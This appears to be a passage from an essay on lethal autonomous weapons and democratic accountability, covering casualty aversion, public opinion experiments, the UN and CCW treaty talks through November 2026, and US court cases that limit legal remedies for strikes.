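If support for a war falls by 15 percentage points with each tenfold rise in casualties, a war that 60 percent of people support at 100 casualties would have 45 percent support at 1,000 and 30 percent at 10,000. Each early casualty therefore reduces support far more than each later one. The formula can't describe a war with no casualties, because it would predict infinite support.

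*Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009), by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, argues that public opinion depends on more than casualties, and that Americans will tolerate losses if they expect to win and think the war is right. On this view, eliminating casualties would not preserve support for a war that voters thought was failing.

NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 came close to what the critics fear. The alliance bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. A resolution to authorise American participation failed in the House of Representatives on a 213 to 213 tie, but the bombing continued. In a 2012 essay for the New York Times, Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, asked whether drones were undermining democracy by letting presidents fight without putting troops at risk.

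Governments have since expressed the same concern. *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, quotes a November 2025 resolution that lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the dangers.

The argument applies to remote weapons in general more than to autonomous ones. Replacing a bomber crew with a pilot at a base in Nevada removes nearly all the risk to the attacker, and letting the drone choose its own targets makes that pilot no safer. Autonomy instead lets a government run a much bigger campaign with the same number of people, so it may never need to call up reserves. Drones also do not guarantee a war without casualties, as the enormous losses of both armies in Ukraine show.

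### What people support in experiments

Polls that ask about autonomous weapons in general find opposition. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans, and 55 percent opposed the weapons. The polling firm Ipsos questioned about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for Stop Killer Robots in late 2020 and early 2021. Ipsos explained that the weapons, unlike the drones of the day, select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how people felt about using them in war. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favor.

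Campaigners use such figures in a legal argument. The Martens Clause, part of the law of war since 1899, protects people under "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. They argue that a weapon most people find repugnant may therefore already be unlawful.

Michael Horowitz objected that these polls asked about autonomous weapons without giving any context. In two survey experiments published in 2016, he gave Americans different reasons for having the weapons. Participants were more likely to support developing them if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more likely to support using them if this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in 2024 that Americans' attitudes also depended on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones.

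Opposition weakens when people are told that a weapon protects soldiers, and governments nearly always describe their weapons that way, so public opposition is a poor safeguard. The argument from the Martens clause is also fragile, because the public conscience it relies on seems to depend on how the question is worded.

Other experiments have tested support for an attack rather than a weapon. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans backed drone strikes more readily than operations with ground troops, though they describe the effects as nuanced. These drones had pilots, so the results show how support changes when attackers are safe but provide little evidence about machines that choose targets.

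Erik Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) finds that drones lead leaders to use force more often, because they risk less, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to grow into wars. In his war games, national security professionals responded less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Similarly, after Iran destroyed an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

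There is reasonable evidence that reducing the risk to an attacker's own troops lowers the barrier to small operations, but much less evidence that it makes large wars popular. The experiments probably understate one danger, because every participant has just been told about the operation, while real voters may never learn that a strike took place, particularly if none of their country's soldiers die.

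Criticism can change people's minds when they hear it. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in 2016 that Americans became less supportive of drone strikes after reading that the strikes broke international law, while arguments about military effectiveness mattered less. Campaign groups can therefore have some influence over opinion at home, even when they can't get a treaty.

### Campaigners and the UN talks

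The campaign for a treaty began in earnest in November 2012, when the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 two days later, too soon to have been a response. Stop Killer Robots launched its public campaign in April 2013.

Campaigners took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. One of its five protocols banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, which gave campaigners an encouraging precedent. Talks on autonomous weapons under the convention started in May 2014.

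The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting that rule in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Members still endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines. That principle is not binding and doesn't specify which people are responsible.

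In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of governmental experts (GGE) to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 countries held that view a year later. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

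Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass but isn't binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on these weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against. China and Israel were among those that abstained.

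The committee later voted 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The full UN General Assembly then passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for the committee's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Support for a treaty is smaller than these majorities, because a state can vote for a resolution that encourages talks without wanting binding rules. In November 2026, by Stop Killer Robots' own count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

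### Geneva, November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as a deadline, asked delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

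The United States preferred voluntary norms to binding rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In an earlier paper, Russia had asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

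In 2025 the United States also voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI more broadly, although it had supported a similar one the year before. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States said the resolution could lead to an "unwelcome and unhelpful" system of global governance. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no.

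The proposal for a protocol weakened day by day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
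| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The last deletion removed the words Guterres had used. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of this account of a closed meeting rest on what delegates reportedly said. But other reports agree on the outcome. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

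The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a step forward. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

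The conference changed little for anyone seeking accountability. It prohibited no weapon and required no government to keep or publish a record. Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they did in 2026. The drafting may still be useful, because a finished text would give the majority something to adopt elsewhere if the CCW fails again.

After 14 years, campaigners have not won a binding rule for armies that applies specifically to autonomous weapons. They have put human control at the centre of the debate and made governments state positions that others can hold them to. The Pentagon's critics, for instance, can compare its statements in Geneva with its own directive. This achievement is modest, but without it the vote that was lost would probably never have been held.

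### Why courts rarely help

Victims' families could in theory ask a judge to obtain the records and decide who was at fault. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 tried this in the United States, where they sued the government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the Vincennes.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. Under the principle of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress consented to many negligence claims in a 1946 law, but excluded claims arising from the armed forces' combat activities in time of war. The judges held that the fighting with Iran counted as a time of war even though Congress had not declared war. They rejected the claim against the companies because holding them liable would have created a duty of care that the exclusion was meant to rule out.

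The second part of the ruling matters more for autonomous weapons. If a contractor adds a civilian radar to a munition's target list, it is the party most obviously at fault. Its lawyers would certainly cite *Koohi*, though other courts might distinguish the case from that of a warship under fire.

A claim that is not barred by immunity can still fail for lack of evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold material whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a suit by the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash, and allowed the Air Force to withhold its accident report from them. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no obvious military secrets. Officials would have a more plausible reason to keep targeting software secret, and judges would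 find it harder to tell whether that reason was genuine.

Courts may also decline to review a strike. In August 2012 an American drone in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and a relative who was a policeman. Their family asked an American court to declare the strike unlawful. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2017, holding that courts could not second-guess a military decision that belonged to the elected branches. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but wrote that congressional oversight "is a joke" and asked who would check the executive if judges did not.

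Members of the family also sued Germany, because signals for American drones pass through Ramstein air base. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if its own authority is sufficiently involved and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of the law of war. That reasoning could allow future cases against allies who host the data links or servers that another country's weapons use.

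### Human control over the decision to fight

If courts leave these questions to elected leaders, voters need some control over those leaders' decisions. Most proposals for human control concern weapons already searching for a target. In *AI and the decision to go to war* (2024), Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argue that scholars have neglected the earlier question of how AI may influence whether states fight. One danger is that a prime minister may cite a model's prediction of an enemy attack but be unable to explain to parliament how the model reached it.

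The usual elements of meaningful human control apply fairly well to the decision to go to war. A legislature would need to know what role software played in the case for war, have time to debate it, and be able to end the campaign. The U.S. Congress could amend the War Powers Resolution so that "hostilities" included any sustained campaign of strikes, even if no American was in danger. This would stop the president from avoiding the resolution's 60-day limit by sending machines instead of troops.

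This proposal directly addresses the problem of war without casualties, because a legal deadline can prompt a debate when soldiers' deaths no longer do. It is much less useful against sudden attacks, when a government has to respond before any legislature can meet. A president's party may also vote as the president wishes, and citizens can approve a bad war even with excellent information. But they would then at least share responsibility for it, as the principle that civilians have a right to be wrong assumes.

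Opponents reply that publicity and treaties restrain open societies more than closed ones. American reporters can sue the Pentagon for its files, but Russian reporters can't safely do the same in Moscow. A democracy that signed a treaty would face scrutiny from its own courts and press, while a dictatorship could sign and cheat. Autonomous weapons make cheating easier because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one, and a foreign inspector would see no difference in the aircraft.

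A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could come under the same strain as the ban on anti-personnel mines. Most of the world's states agreed to that ban in 1997, in a treaty they negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because consensus there had failed. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave, citing the threat it posed. The ban did, however, lead many other countries to destroy their stocks of mines.

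The reply is much weaker as an argument against publicity at home. Publishing the weaknesses of a weapon's homing sensor before a battle would help an enemy, but announcing afterwards who approved a strike, and on what information, usually would not. American voters need to know why missiles hit a school in Minab, even if Russians never learn who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Legislators can also vote on whether to continue a bombing campaign without disclosing how its weapons recognise targets.
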